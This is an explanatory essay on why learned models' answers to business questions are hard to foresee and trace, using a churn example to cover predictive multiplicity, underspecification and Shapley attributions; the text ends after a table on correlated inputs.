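# Why managers find it hard to foresee, trace and control a learning algorithm's answers to business questions

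## How does a learning algorithm answer a business question?

A learning algorithm builds a model from past data, whereas an ordinary computer program follows rules that a person wrote. The model is a function that takes in information about a case, called its inputs, and returns an answer. Firms use such models for business questions, which are questions they must settle in order to act, such as which customers will leave within 90 days or how much stock to send to a shop. More recently, some firms have begun to hand whole analyses to AI analysts, which are language-model agents that query company data and report a conclusion.

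Managers who rely on these answers often cannot predict what the model will answer for a given case, and often cannot tell afterwards how much each input counted. People's answers can present the same difficulties. A head of sales who asks an experienced colleague whether a client is about to leave may get a good answer and a poor explanation. However, a model reaches its answers differently, and the difference is easiest to see by following one question from its wording to the number on the manager's screen.

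### From the question to the answer

Suppose a telephone company wants to know whether each customer will leave within 90 days. A learning algorithm cannot work on that question directly, so someone first has to replace it with a target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the question and that the company's records contain for past customers. A natural choice is whether the company received a cancellation within 90 days of the first of the month. This target settles cases that the question left open. A customer who keeps her contract but moves four of her five lines to a competitor counts as staying, and a customer who dies counts as leaving if his family cancels the contract.

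Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, separates three easily confused tasks: predicting a risk, appraising how reliable the prediction is, and justifying an action. Eduardo points out that predicting a target accurately does not show that the target represents what the decision needs. The telephone company presumably wants to decide whom to call with an offer, so it needs to find the customers whom a call would keep. A model could predict cancellations accurately and still send the callers to people who have already decided to leave.

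The next step is to choose the inputs. A working model may have hundreds, but this example uses two: whether the customer's price went up in the last three months, and whether the customer complained in that time. The company has to know both by the date of the prediction. An input such as "final bill issued" would match the target almost perfectly in old records, but it would be useless for a customer who has not left yet.

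Then the learning algorithm needs past customers whose outcome the company already knows. Suppose there are 10,000 of them (the figures are invented). Two yes-or-no inputs make four kinds of customer, and the simplest conceivable learning algorithm just counts:

| Price rise | Complaint | Past customers | Left within 90 days | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| Yes | No | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
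| No | Yes | 1,500 | 225 | 15% |
| Yes | Yes | 500 | 300 | 60% |

With many inputs, counting no longer works, because most combinations occur once or never among past customers. Many learning algorithms therefore use adjustable numbers, called weights. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, computes an answer for each past customer, measures how far those answers are from what happened, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling, and the function defined by the final weights is the model. Other algorithms repeatedly split the customers into smaller groups, for instance, but they too search for a function whose error on past cases is small. Practitioners call this search training. Careful builders keep some past cases, called held-out data, out of training and use them afterwards to test the model.

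For a new customer with a price rise and a complaint, the model's answer is 60%. To turn that into a yes or a no, somebody at the company has to choose a threshold, such as calling everyone above 30%. The threshold depends on what a call costs and what a customer is worth, neither of which is in the model.

### A rule, a scorecard and a learned model

Before learning algorithms, the manager might have written a rule to call every customer who had complained. Anyone can apply this rule and see why a given customer is on the list. But it treats the customer at 15% the same as the customer at 60%, and it leaves out the 10% group.

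A points scorecard makes finer distinctions. Every customer starts with 5 points, a price rise adds 5 and a complaint adds 10, with each point standing for one percentage point of risk. The manager can take these numbers from the first three rows of the table, so the scorecard is exactly right for those rows. For a customer with both a price rise and a complaint, it gives 5 + 5 + 10 = 20%. This is below the 30% threshold, so nobody calls, although 300 of the 500 past customers with both left.

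The missing 40 points are an interaction, a case where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A price rise adds 5 points to the risk of a customer who has not complained and 45 points to the risk of one who has. In general, for two yes-or-no inputs, the size of the interaction is

risk with both − risk with the first only − risk with the second only + risk with neither,

which here is 60 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 40. If the separate effects simply added up, it would be zero.

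Replacing addition with another way of combining the two effects does not fix the scorecard. A price rise doubles the 5% risk and a complaint triples it, so multiplying gives 30% for customers with both. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, combines the effects on the scale of odds (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying), which gives about 27%. Fitting the points to all 10,000 customers at once does not fix the scorecard either. The additive scorecard with the smallest squared error gives 3%, 16%, 23% and 36% for the four rows, and is now wrong in all of them.

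A manager who suspected the interaction could add a line to the scorecard that adds 40 when both conditions hold. The learned model has the advantage of finding the interaction without anyone having to suspect it. Where the effects of the inputs simply add together, the scorecard predicts just as well, and the manager can still work out its answers on paper.

### Foreseeing the answer and tracing it

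Foreseeing an answer means saying what the model will answer for a given case before running it. Tracing an answer means establishing how much each input contributed to it once the model has given it. A manager may well be able to do one without the other, although people tend to complain about both by calling the model a "black box".

A manager with the four learned risks printed on a card can foresee every answer the model will give. A customer whose risk is 60% might ask whether the price rise or the complaint mattered more. The risk is 55 percentage points higher than for a customer who had neither. The two separate effects account for 15 of those points, and the other 40 appear only when both inputs are present. The card doesn't show how to divide those 40 points between the two inputs, so the manager has no obvious way to trace the answer, even though she could foresee it. Analysts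 have attribution methods, which assign each input a number for its share, but these need a convention for splitting the joint effect.

The reverse case is a scorecard with 300 lines, whose points the company recalculates every night. No manager can remember all 300 lines, and she could only guess a particular customer's score for tomorrow. But once the score exists, she can easily trace it, because each line shows the points it added and the points sum to the total.

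Most learned models of any size have too many combinations to fit on a card, and they have no list of separate points for a manager to read.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from inputs to an answer. Jenna Burrell's much-cited 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"* traces opacity to three sources: a firm may hide the workings on purpose, the person looking may lack technical skill, and the models themselves use mathematical procedures with very many inputs, which do not match the way people reason. A telephone company that buys its model from a vendor may meet all three. It can negotiate for access to the code and hire somebody who can read it, but the mismatch with human reasoning will remain.

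In *Working and Organizing in the Age of the Learning Algorithm*, Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh (2018) built on Burrell's account to examine what was new about these systems for people who study organisations. They use "learning algorithms" broadly, to mean technologies that produce responses, classifications or predictions like those of a knowledge worker, and they single out four aspects of these technologies.

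The first, black-boxed performance, is another term for opacity. The three scholars grant that older programs could also be secret or hard to read, but a person had at least specified the instructions, whereas a learning algorithm relies on weights that change as data come in. Even its developers may therefore understand the code but not the result. The scholars give the example of Twitter, which activists of the Occupy Wall Street movement accused of keeping their protest off its list of trending topics. The engineers denied any censorship and could explain the code they had written, but not why the topic had failed to trend. The example is telling, though the testimony is second-hand and comes from a company defending itself.

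Faraj and colleagues call the second aspect comprehensive digitization, which means that firms combine data from settings that used to be separate and so increase the number of inputs. They report that Facebook collected about 100 dimensions of user activity and joined them to outside databases on matters such as income and pharmacy purchases. The third aspect, anticipatory quantification, means that the output is a likelihood, so firms come to treat people according to what they will probably do. The fourth, hidden politics, refers to the value choices that designers make, often informally, when they select and classify the data. Deciding to count a customer with one remaining line as "staying" is a small commercial example. Faraj and colleagues also see a possible benefit in opacity, since people who do not know how a system reaches its result have less chance to game it.

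Their conceptual essay collects other people's examples, and it generalises too far for the cases discussed here when it describes weights that each additional data point refines. Some systems work that way, but a company can also train a model, freeze it and retrain it every month or quarter. Between retrainings, the same inputs give the same answer, apart from any randomness the builders included on purpose. A frozen model can be just as hard to trace, but it doesn't change while someone tests it.

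### Levels of knowledge

Since a manager can know more or less about an answer, it helps to have a scale. Call the manager's level of knowledge how much she knows about an answer's reliability, grounds and limits. For the customer at 60% it might rise like this:

1. She has only the answer. The screen shows 60%.
2. She knows the track record. Among held-out customers for whom the model's answer was near 60%, about 60 in every 100 left.
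3. She knows which inputs mattered. The price rise and the complaint moved the answer; the customer's region, in a model that includes it, did not.
4. She can state what would change the answer. Without the price rise it would be 15%, and without the complaint 10%.

Managers don't always take these steps in order. A manager with a paper scorecard starts at the fourth step and may have skipped the second. If so, she knows exactly how the scorecard reaches 20% but doesn't know that the figure is wrong.

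Grading knowledge in this way has a precedent in the study of factories. In *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge*, Bohn (1994) proposed a scale for how well a firm understands a production process, arguing that the firm's level determines how it should control the process and whether it can automate it. Bohn credits better process knowledge for Chaparral Steel doubling the output of its original furnace and caster with little new capital, and for chip makers routinely raising the share of usable chips from below 40% to above 80% over several years.

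The scale has eight levels. Burns (2004), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, restates it mathematically, with output as a function of inputs, Y = f(X). Each level describes what people know about how one input affects one output. Level 1 is complete ignorance and level 8 is complete knowledge, and no real process is at either level. In between, people become aware of the input, then learn to measure it and then to control its average. Later they learn to correct for deviations after they occur, and finally before they occur. Alstete (2007), in *An assessment of knowledge growth stages in organizations*, asked employees of 50 companies to place their own firms on the scale, and the answers fell between measuring and controlling the average. These answers give a rough impression at best, because they are self-ratings of whole firms on a scale made for single variables.

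Burns saw that limitation and instead studied individual knowledge by interviewing staff from four product development projects at an American manufacturer. Interviewers repeatedly asked how people measured a given output, which inputs influenced it and why. People who recited the standard operating procedure and, when pressed, knew nothing more received the lowest mark for depth. Interviewers could put the same questions to a manager using a model of churn, the business term for customers leaving.

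Bohn's later *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (2005) has a separate scale for knowledge of the relationship between two variables. At stage 0, nobody suspects a connection. At stage 1, people know that the two variables go together, at stage 2 which one causes the other, and at stage 3 how much a change in the cause changes the effect. At stage 4, they have a scientific model of the relationship. Stage 5 is complete knowledge, which is again unattainable.

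A manager on the fourth of the steps above can state that removing the price rise lowers the model's answer from 60% to 15%. On this scale, that is stage 3 knowledge, a magnitude, but only of the model. Her knowledge of the customers may still be at stage 1, where she knows only that price rises, complaints and departures tend to occur together. Perhaps the company raised prices mainly on old contracts, whose holders were already inclined to leave. Cancelling the price rise would then change the model's answer by 45 percentage points but hardly affect the customer's behaviour. A learning algorithm can therefore give a manager a precise number about the model without adding to her knowledge of the business.

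Bohn also compared how much people know about a production step with how rigidly they specify it in advance. The two normally increase together, because writing a good program for a machine tool takes extensive, explicit knowledge. A step works badly when people specify it more rigidly than their knowledge supports. A learned model, however, can be specified exactly without such knowledge. The telephone company's model is a complete procedure, yet nobody needed to understand customers to write it. It may even work well, judging by its track record, but the company lacks what Bohn calls know-why. He notes that people without it are poorly placed to find the fault when something goes wrong.

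The comparison is limited because Bohn confined the later analysis to "hard engineering", where he could assume that a true and fully deterministic network of causes exists even if no one ever knows all of it. That assumption does not cover customers' motives, since customers can change their minds after reading about a competitor's offer.

Still, the idea behind the 1994 scale, that what people know about a process should decide how they run it, applies to models too, and more recent management research has turned it into a set of decisions. *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (Berente, Gu and colleagues, 2021) groups these under three connected facets: autonomy, learning and inscrutability. For the telephone company, autonomy is whether the model only ranks customers for a human caller or sends out discounts by itself. Learning covers how often the company retrains the model and on which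 data. Inscrutability is also partly a choice, since the company could have kept the scorecard. A decision about one facet affects the others. If the company retrains the model every night, the track record that the manager studied last month belongs to a model no longer in use, so she has less reason to let the current one spend money without her approval.

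## Why can the exact answer not be foreseen?

The telephone company's frozen model is more repeatable than an AI analyst because its weights and the customer's details determine its answer. A computer can calculate that answer in a fraction of a second, but the manager cannot say what it will be until the computer has run. This is partly because of the model she has and partly because training could have produced a different one.

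### A billion kinds of customer

If the model had 30 yes-or-no inputs instead of two, there would be 2³⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion kinds of customer. Ten million customer records would cover fewer than 1% of these kinds, even if no two customers were alike.

The number of combinations matters because inputs can interact. If their effects only added up, a points scorecard would cover all 1.07 billion combinations with 31 numbers (a starting value and the points for each input), and a patient manager could learn them. But thirty inputs form 435 pairs, so a model in which every pair may interact needs 466 numbers. Adding the 4,060 groups of three brings the total to 4,526, and a model that allows interactions among any number of inputs needs one number for each of the 1.07 billion combinations. No working model uses every possible interaction, but the manager does not know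 which ones it learned in training. She may know that a complaint counts for more after a price rise, but not that it counts for less if the customer is on a long contract.

Thresholds also make the exact answer hard to foresee. If the company calls everyone whose risk is above 30%, a customer at 30.1% gets a call but one at 29.9% doesn't, so a manager who could guess every risk to within a percentage point would still get some decisions wrong. Many models also have internal thresholds. A model that repeatedly splits customers into groups may give one answer up to the 24th month of a contract and another from the 25th, and the month where it splits them may depend on whether the customer has complained.

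A manager can predict the algorithm's answer well enough in easy cases, such as a low risk for a customer who has just signed up for two years and has never complained. The answers she cannot foresee are mostly for customers with some inputs that suggest a high risk and others that suggest a low one, and these are probably the customers she most wants advice about.

### Other models that would have done as well

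Competent teams often get different answers from the same records, because many different models can fit the records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

To define it, let F be the kind of model the company is considering, L(f) the error of a model f, and L* the smallest error that any model in F achieves. The Rashomon set for a margin ε contains every model whose error is within ε of the best:

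R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned the effect into something a company can measure. They start from a baseline model h₀, the one the company would normally use. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if some model h in the Rashomon set gives at least one person a different answer, so that h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for some person i with inputs xᵢ. Two measures show how serious this is:

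ambiguity = the share of people i for whom at least one h in R(ε) has h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)

discrepancy = the largest share of people i with h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) that any single h in R(ε) produces

Ambiguity is the number of people whose answer depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy is the number of answers that could change if the company switched to a single rival model. Marx and colleagues recommend a margin above zero because a model that does slightly worse on past data may do better in use, and a company would struggle to justify excluding it over such a small difference.

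### How far can two accurate models disagree?

Take two models that each misjudge 100 of 1,000 customers. With yes-or-no answers, they disagree about a customer exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If both misjudge the same 100 customers, they never disagree. If no customer is on both lists of errors, they disagree about 200. When k customers are on both lists,

disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2k,

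and k can be anything from 0 to 100. If the errors fell independently of each other, about ten customers would be on both lists and the models would disagree about 180. Two models with 90% accuracy may therefore agree about everyone or contradict each other about a fifth of the customers, and the accuracy figure gives no hint which.

Marx and colleagues prove that, in general, discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. If a model is wrong about 2% of customers, an equally accurate model can differ from it on at most 4%. Ambiguity can be much higher, because it counts every customer on whom at least one competing model differs from the baseline. If ten models each misjudge a different 100 of the 1,000 customers, all are 90% accurate, but there is no customer on whom all ten agree.

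A small example from the same paper shows that discrepancy can reach its limit. Two yes-or-no inputs divide 100 people into four groups of 25, and the outcome is positive when exactly one of the inputs is present. This is an interaction, so no points scorecard with a threshold can get all four groups right. The best scorecards misjudge only one group, which can be any of the four, so there are four of them, each 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and all 100 people would get a different answer from at least one of the four. A model that could represent the interaction would get everyone right, and there would be no conflict. Using a simple model therefore does not protect a company from predictive multiplicity and can even cause it.

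Marx and colleagues tested models on real data from the COMPAS dataset, a set of criminal defendants' records published by the news organisation ProPublica. The task is to predict who will reoffend. A scorecard-like model 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44%, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen. These figures are worst cases, because the researchers used an exact search to find the model that disagreed most with the best one and, for the 44% figure, looked for a separate conflicting model for each person. A team that retrained its model a few times would probably find less conflict.

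Yes-or-no answers can also exaggerate how much models disagree. If two models put a customer's risk at 29% and 31%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the company's threshold even though they barely differ. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore adapts both measures to risk scores, and counts a person only if a competing model changes the estimate by at least a stated amount. If that amount were ten percentage points, this customer would not be counted, but one with estimates of 20% and 45% would be.

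### Forecasts that point in opposite directions

The answer to many business questions is a path over time, such as how much stock a shop will need on each of the next seven days. An average error narrows down a path even less than it does a single answer. Suppose a retailer accepts an average error of 10 units a day over a week, or 70 units in total. Two models could both meet this standard by being exact on every day except Saturday, when one forecasts 70 units too many and the other 70 too few. Their Saturday forecasts would then be 140 units apart.

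Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, prove a general version of this. The largest possible gap between two equally good forecasts grows with the length of the forecast, and sufficiently flexible kinds of model can reach it. The researchers, from J.P. Morgan AI Research and Imperial College London, then measured how far real models differ. They trained 19 neural-network designs on 11 public datasets, with ten random starting points and several settings, and kept every model whose error on validation data was within 5% of the best. For each step of a forecast, they checked whether the models agreed that the series would rise or fall, and they compared the dates on which the models placed the peak. A selection of the results:

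| Data | Steps where at least one model contradicts another | Average share of models in the minority | Gap between earliest and latest predicted peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic series (FRED-MD) | 47% | 8% | 28% of the forecast period |
| Electricity prices | 66% | 10% | 45% |
| Gasoline | 93% | 22% | 74% |
| Weather | 100% | 33% | 80% |
| Exchange rates | 100% | 41% | 80% |
| Mean of all 11 datasets | 80% | 20% | 57% |

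A step counts towards the 80% in the last row even if only one model differs from the others on direction, and some of these sets contain hundreds of models. The 20% is a better guide to what a company would find if it picked one of the models at random. At a typical step, about four models in five agree on the direction. Albini and colleagues also report that, at a typical starting date, some pair of models moves in opposite directions on 84% of steps. That figure uses the most divergent pair for each date and the highest value among the forecasts, their successive revisions and their errors. When the pair has to stay the same across all dates, the figure for the most divergent pair is 57%.

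The size of the gap between two forecasts was a poor guide to whether they agreed on direction, shape or timing. Two forecasts may be only a few units apart every day and still disagree about whether demand is rising. Across the datasets, the average rank correlation between the gap and these kinds of disagreement was never above 0.47 (1 is a perfect match) and was often close to zero.

In a case study, the researchers looked at features of a forecast on which decisions usually depend. For Bitcoin, 75 of 173 near-best models predicted that the price would rise over the following week and 98 that it would fall. This is unsurprising, since even the best model forecast Bitcoin badly. The electricity examples are harder to dismiss, because the best models for Australian demand made less than half the error of a naive forecast. For demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models put the peak on the same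 evening and 167 on the following morning. A power company that used one of these models to schedule its plants would get a definite time for the peak and no sign that an equally good model predicted the other time.

The researchers chose these single forecasts as illustrations, and nobody in the study used them to make a decision. But they show that a forecast can fail to settle what a manager wants to know even when the average error is respectable.

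### Why training ends at one model and not another

The learning algorithm produces one model from the Rashomon set without anyone at the company choosing it by hand. Which model it produces may depend on details that no one regards as a decision. The usual example is the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's supposedly random choices, including the model's arbitrary starting weights.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data held back from training. They retrained production-grade systems for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The resulting models scored about the same on the usual test, but in every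 application the researchers studied, they differed on stress tests, which examine, for instance, how a model performs for particular subgroups or on deliberately altered inputs.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the data give every accurate model the same flaw. In their example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that did well on those images would have used the ink, just as any accurate churn model would use "final bill issued" if the company left it among the inputs. With underspecification, the flaw varies from one training run to another. One run might produce a model that relies heavily on the customer's region, and another, with a different seed, a model that relies on the age of her phone. The company cannot tell from the usual test which model it has received.

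D'Amour and colleagues focused mainly on models used in conditions unlike those of their training. Predictive multiplicity can appear without such a change, even among the customers whose data was used to train the model.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, go further and argue that the training of a neural network behaves like the complex systems that scientists study in nature. In its simplest form, one step of training changes each weight as follows:

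new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The slope depends on the current values of all the weights, so each weight's change affects the next changes to the others. A much simpler calculation illustrates how repeating such a step many times can make the result hard to foresee. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x) ten times. Starting from 0.51 gives about 0.530, and starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. Each step is easy to calculate, but few people would guess the tenth result without working through the first nine.

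The two philosophers point to three features of training: this feedback among the weights, sensitivity to how training starts, and sensitivity to the training data. To illustrate sensitivity to the data, they cite an experiment by Koh and Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. Retraining the model with that image reversed its answers for 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed the alteration to do damage, so a single wrong entry in a customer database will hardly ever have such an effect. But the experiment shows that a small change in the data can have a large effect on the answers.

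The comparison with nature has other weaknesses. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that the method of choosing the starting weights matters more than their precise values, so the popular image of a butterfly causing a storm would overstate their evidence. They also note that developers, unlike meteorologists, have complete access to the system. A team that keeps the code, the data and the seed can run the training again and get the same model, apart from small effects of the hardware, even though the first result was hard to foresee. Stein and Raidl's argument is about neural networks, though they suspect that it extends to other learning algorithms. However, logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights for given data, and training reaches it from any starting point. A company that uses it avoids the effect of the seed, but its other choices, such as which inputs to include and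 which months of data to use, can still lead to different good models.

### Totals are easier to foresee

A serious objection is that managers often need to know only how many customers will leave, and totals can be predictable even when individual cases are not. For example, an insurer can set its premiums without knowing whose house will burn down.

The invented figures for the telephone company illustrate this. Of its 10,000 past customers, 1,025 left. If another 10,000 customers have the same mix of price rises and complaints, and each leaves or stays independently with the learned risk, the number who leave will be between about 970 and 1,080 in 19 cases out of 20. That range is narrow enough for a budget, even though the model can predict only a 60% chance of leaving for each customer in the riskiest group.

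Models that contradict each other about individuals can also agree on the total. The two earlier models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 customers. If 200 customers really leave, and each model misses 50 of them and raises 50 false alarms, both correctly predict 200 departures, although they may disagree about as many as 200 customers. D'Amour and colleagues describe a test on held-out data as a kind of contract about aggregate performance on future cases of the same sort, which may be all that a finance department wants. Stein and Raidl mention that ecologists can describe the rise and fall of predator and prey populations with a formula but cannot predict the outcome of a single hunt, and suggest that a similarly coarse view might help with machine learning.

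The objection holds for many business questions, but it depends on conditions that accuracy does not guarantee. The errors have to balance. If one model's 100 errors are all false alarms and the other's are all missed leavers, they predict 300 and 100 departures, though both are 90% accurate. The individual cases also have to be roughly independent, and customers have to keep behaving as they did when the company collected the data. A competitor's price cut would affect thousands of customers at once, and others' decisions to stay would no longer offset their departures.

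Adding up individual cases is not always enough to make an answer foreseeable. Electricity demand in Queensland is a total over a whole state, yet good models split almost evenly over when it would peak. Much of what moves demand, such as a hot evening, affects everyone at once. How much unforeseeable answers matter to a manager therefore depends on her question. She can often ignore conflicts among individual answers when she is setting next quarter's budget for discounts, but not when she is deciding whether to call a particular customer.

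### Removing the conflict, or measuring it

One response is to make the models agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) starts from an observation by Aaron Roth and colleagues that if two models differ substantially about a group of cases, at least one must be wrong about that group, and past outcomes can show which.

Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, picks the two models that differ most and collects the past cases on which one gives clearly higher risks than the other. It then takes the model with the larger error on those cases and shifts its answers partly towards what happened and partly towards the average of all the models. Suppose model A gives a group of customers an average 50% risk of leaving and model B gives them 20%, while 24% of them left and the average of all the models is 32%. Model A has the larger error,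 so the method shifts its answers. If both goals have equal weight, the shift is half of (24 − 50) plus half of (32 − 50), or −22 points, which brings A down to 28%. The method keeps the change only if it reduces A's error on these cases, and then moves to the next pair.

In tests on four datasets with 25 models each, pairs of models differed by more than five percentage points 91% to nearly 100% less often after reconciliation. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging the models. But another measure, which compares each answer with the outcomes of similar past cases, improved by only 1% to 5%. Reconciliation removes differences between models, so it cannot correct a mistake they all share. The researchers therefore add a second method, local patching, which checks each model against similar past cases and corrects it if it errs mostly in one direction. Used alone, local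 patching improved the measure based on similar cases by 6% to 14% but somewhat reduced accuracy on every dataset.

A third method calls for more caution in business use. If the recorded outcome of a past case contradicts a confident average prediction from the models, the method treats the case as an outlier and reverses the outcome in the training data. This may be sensible where the records contain many typing errors. But in a churn database, the method would change the record of a customer who left unexpectedly to show that she stayed, when she may be the customer the company should learn from.

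Another response leaves the models as they are and reports how much they conflict about each case. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio. If n₁ models in the Rashomon set answer yes for a customer and n₀ answer no, then

conflict ratio = the smaller of n₁ and n₀, divided by n₁ + n₀.

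The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 130 of 200 models recommend calling a customer and 70 do not, the ratio is 0.35. The European Union's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to give information about accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest the conflict ratio as one way to supply this information, and they recommend that a person take part in the decision when the ratio is high.

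The researchers found that a company can estimate the ratio from a modest number of models, without computing the whole Rashomon set. On the COMPAS data, the trees in a complete list of more than two million small decision trees disagreed about roughly 52% of the people, and 500 trees from ordinary training disagreed about roughly 48%. The variety of the models mattered more than their number. In an artificial dataset where half of the outcomes were effectively random, 10,000 trees trained on the same records missed much of the disagreement, while 200 trees trained on random resamples of the records came close to measuring it correctly. If a vendor retrains a model many times on identical data and the answers hardly change, that is therefore only weak evidence that other, similarly accurate models would give the same answers.

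The result also depends on which models count as comparable. In their experiments on the artificial data and on US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best. For the employment data, they therefore included models that were about 68% accurate, when the best reached 78%. Few managers would call those equally good, and a stricter margin could well have shown less conflict.

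*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) presents a consistency score for deciding which cases to send to a human expert. The score combines how clearly a group of models favours one answer with how much each model's answer varies when the input changes slightly. Sending a correct answer to the expert wastes her time, but letting a wrong one through may do harm. In the paper's experiments with language models, checking a group of models instead of a single one substantially reduced the number of wrong answers that got through and moderately increased the number of cases sent to the expert.

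Banerjee and colleagues stress that consistent answers can still be wrong. The telephone company's target counts the customer who keeps one of her five lines as staying, so every well-trained model may predict that she will stay, with a conflict ratio of zero. A high conflict ratio is a good reason to distrust an answer, but a low one doesn't show that the answer is right.

### Why many good models can be useful

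Some researchers see the abundance of good models as an advantage. If many models are about equally accurate, a company can choose among them for other qualities, such as fairness or ease of understanding, and lose little or no accuracy. Haghighat and two colleagues describe this view, and one of them, Cynthia Rudin, has argued for it elsewhere.

The choice of model still affects the people about whom the models disagree. Marx and colleagues think these people should have a say in which model an organisation adopts and be able to contest the answers they receive. That seems right for loans and criminal justice. For a list of customers to call, it is probably enough if the manager knows that somebody chose the model and can ask why.

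The manager has her own reason to care about the Rashomon set, because it may contain a model whose answers she can foresee. In the invented churn data, the scorecard with an extra line for the interaction is one such model. With 30 inputs, such a short model may not exist, so the company has to search for one and compare its error with that of the best complicated model. If the difference is small, the company could reasonably use the short model, and the manager could then work out a customer's risk before opening the program.

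## Why is it hard to tell how much each input counted?

The points scorecard is easy to trace because it has the form of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. For the telephone company,

risk = 5 + 5p + 10c,

where p is 1 if the customer's price went up and 0 if it did not, and c is 1 if she complained and 0 if she did not. A coefficient is the change in the model's answer when its input goes up by one and the other inputs stay the same. The 10 in front of c means that a complaint adds ten percentage points to the risk, whatever else the company knows about the customer.

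Coefficients still need careful reading, because their size depends on the unit of measurement. If the company measured contract length in years instead of months, the coefficient would be twelve times as large, though the input would matter no more. An input's share in a particular answer also depends on what the customer is compared with. If each remaining year of contract lowers the risk by two points, having three years left lowers it by two points compared with having two years left, and by four points compared with having one. But once the manager has chosen a comparison, each input has exactly one share, and the shares add up to the difference in risk.

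### Why an interaction leaves no single weight

The learned model includes the interaction between price rises and complaints, so it needs one more term:

risk = 5 + 5p + 10c + 40pc.

The 5 in front of p looks like the weight of the price rise, but it applies only to customers who have not complained, and it stands there only because of how a programmer happened to record complaints. Let d be 1 if the customer did not complain and 0 if she did. The same model is then

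risk = 15 + 45p − 10d − 40pd.

Every customer gets the same answer as before, but the number in front of p has gone from 5 to 45.

In a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs that can all interact, the price rise could have a different effect for each of the 537 million combinations of the other 29. A manager who asks how much the price rise counted wants one number, so somebody has to decide how to combine these effects.

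### Shapley values

The best-known way to condense them comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group earns among members whose contributions depend on who else takes part. For a model, the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between the model's answer for the customer and its answer for a baseline, such as a customer with no price rise and no complaint.

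Let n be the number of inputs. Let v(S) be the model's answer when the inputs in a set S have the customer's own values and all other inputs have the baseline's values. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds to the inputs already in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that an input adds, over every order in which one could switch the inputs from the baseline's values to the customer's.

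The customer with both a price rise and a complaint has a risk of 60%, against 5% for a customer with neither, so there are 55 points to divide. Two inputs allow two orders. If the price rise comes first, it adds 5 points (from 5% to 10%) and the complaint then adds 50. If the complaint comes first, it adds 10 points (from 5% to 15%) and the price rise then adds 45. The averages are

price rise: ½ × 5 + ½ × 45 = 25

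complaint: ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30.

Each input gets its separate effect plus half of the 40 points that appear only when both are present. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with certain reasonable properties. For instance, the shares add up to the total, inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares, and an input that never adds anything gets zero. These properties are good reasons to adopt an even split as a convention, but nothing in the customer records shows that the price rise was responsible for 20 of the 40 points.

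The result also changes with the baseline:

| Baseline | Its risk | Points to divide | Price rise | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Complaint only | 15% | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Price rise only | 10% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All 10,000 past customers, averaged | 10.25% | 49.75 | 21.75 | 28 |

All four rows are correct for the same customer and model. The complaint gets a 0 in the second row because the baseline customer had complained too, not because the complaint was harmless. If the manager wants to know why this customer stands out among the people who complained last month, the second row is the right one. A screen that lists attributions without naming the baseline could easily mislead her.

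### Two inputs that always agree

Shares can also be unclear when there is no interaction at all. Suppose the service desk counts each customer's complaints over the past year, and the billing system keeps a copy of the count. Call the original a and the copy b. In the company's past data they are always equal. Three models that predict how many points to add to a customer's risk are 2a, a + b and 2b. For a customer with three complaints, using a customer with none as the baseline:

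| Model | Answer when a = 3 and b = 3 | Share of a | Share of b | Answer when a = 3 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a + b | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2b | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

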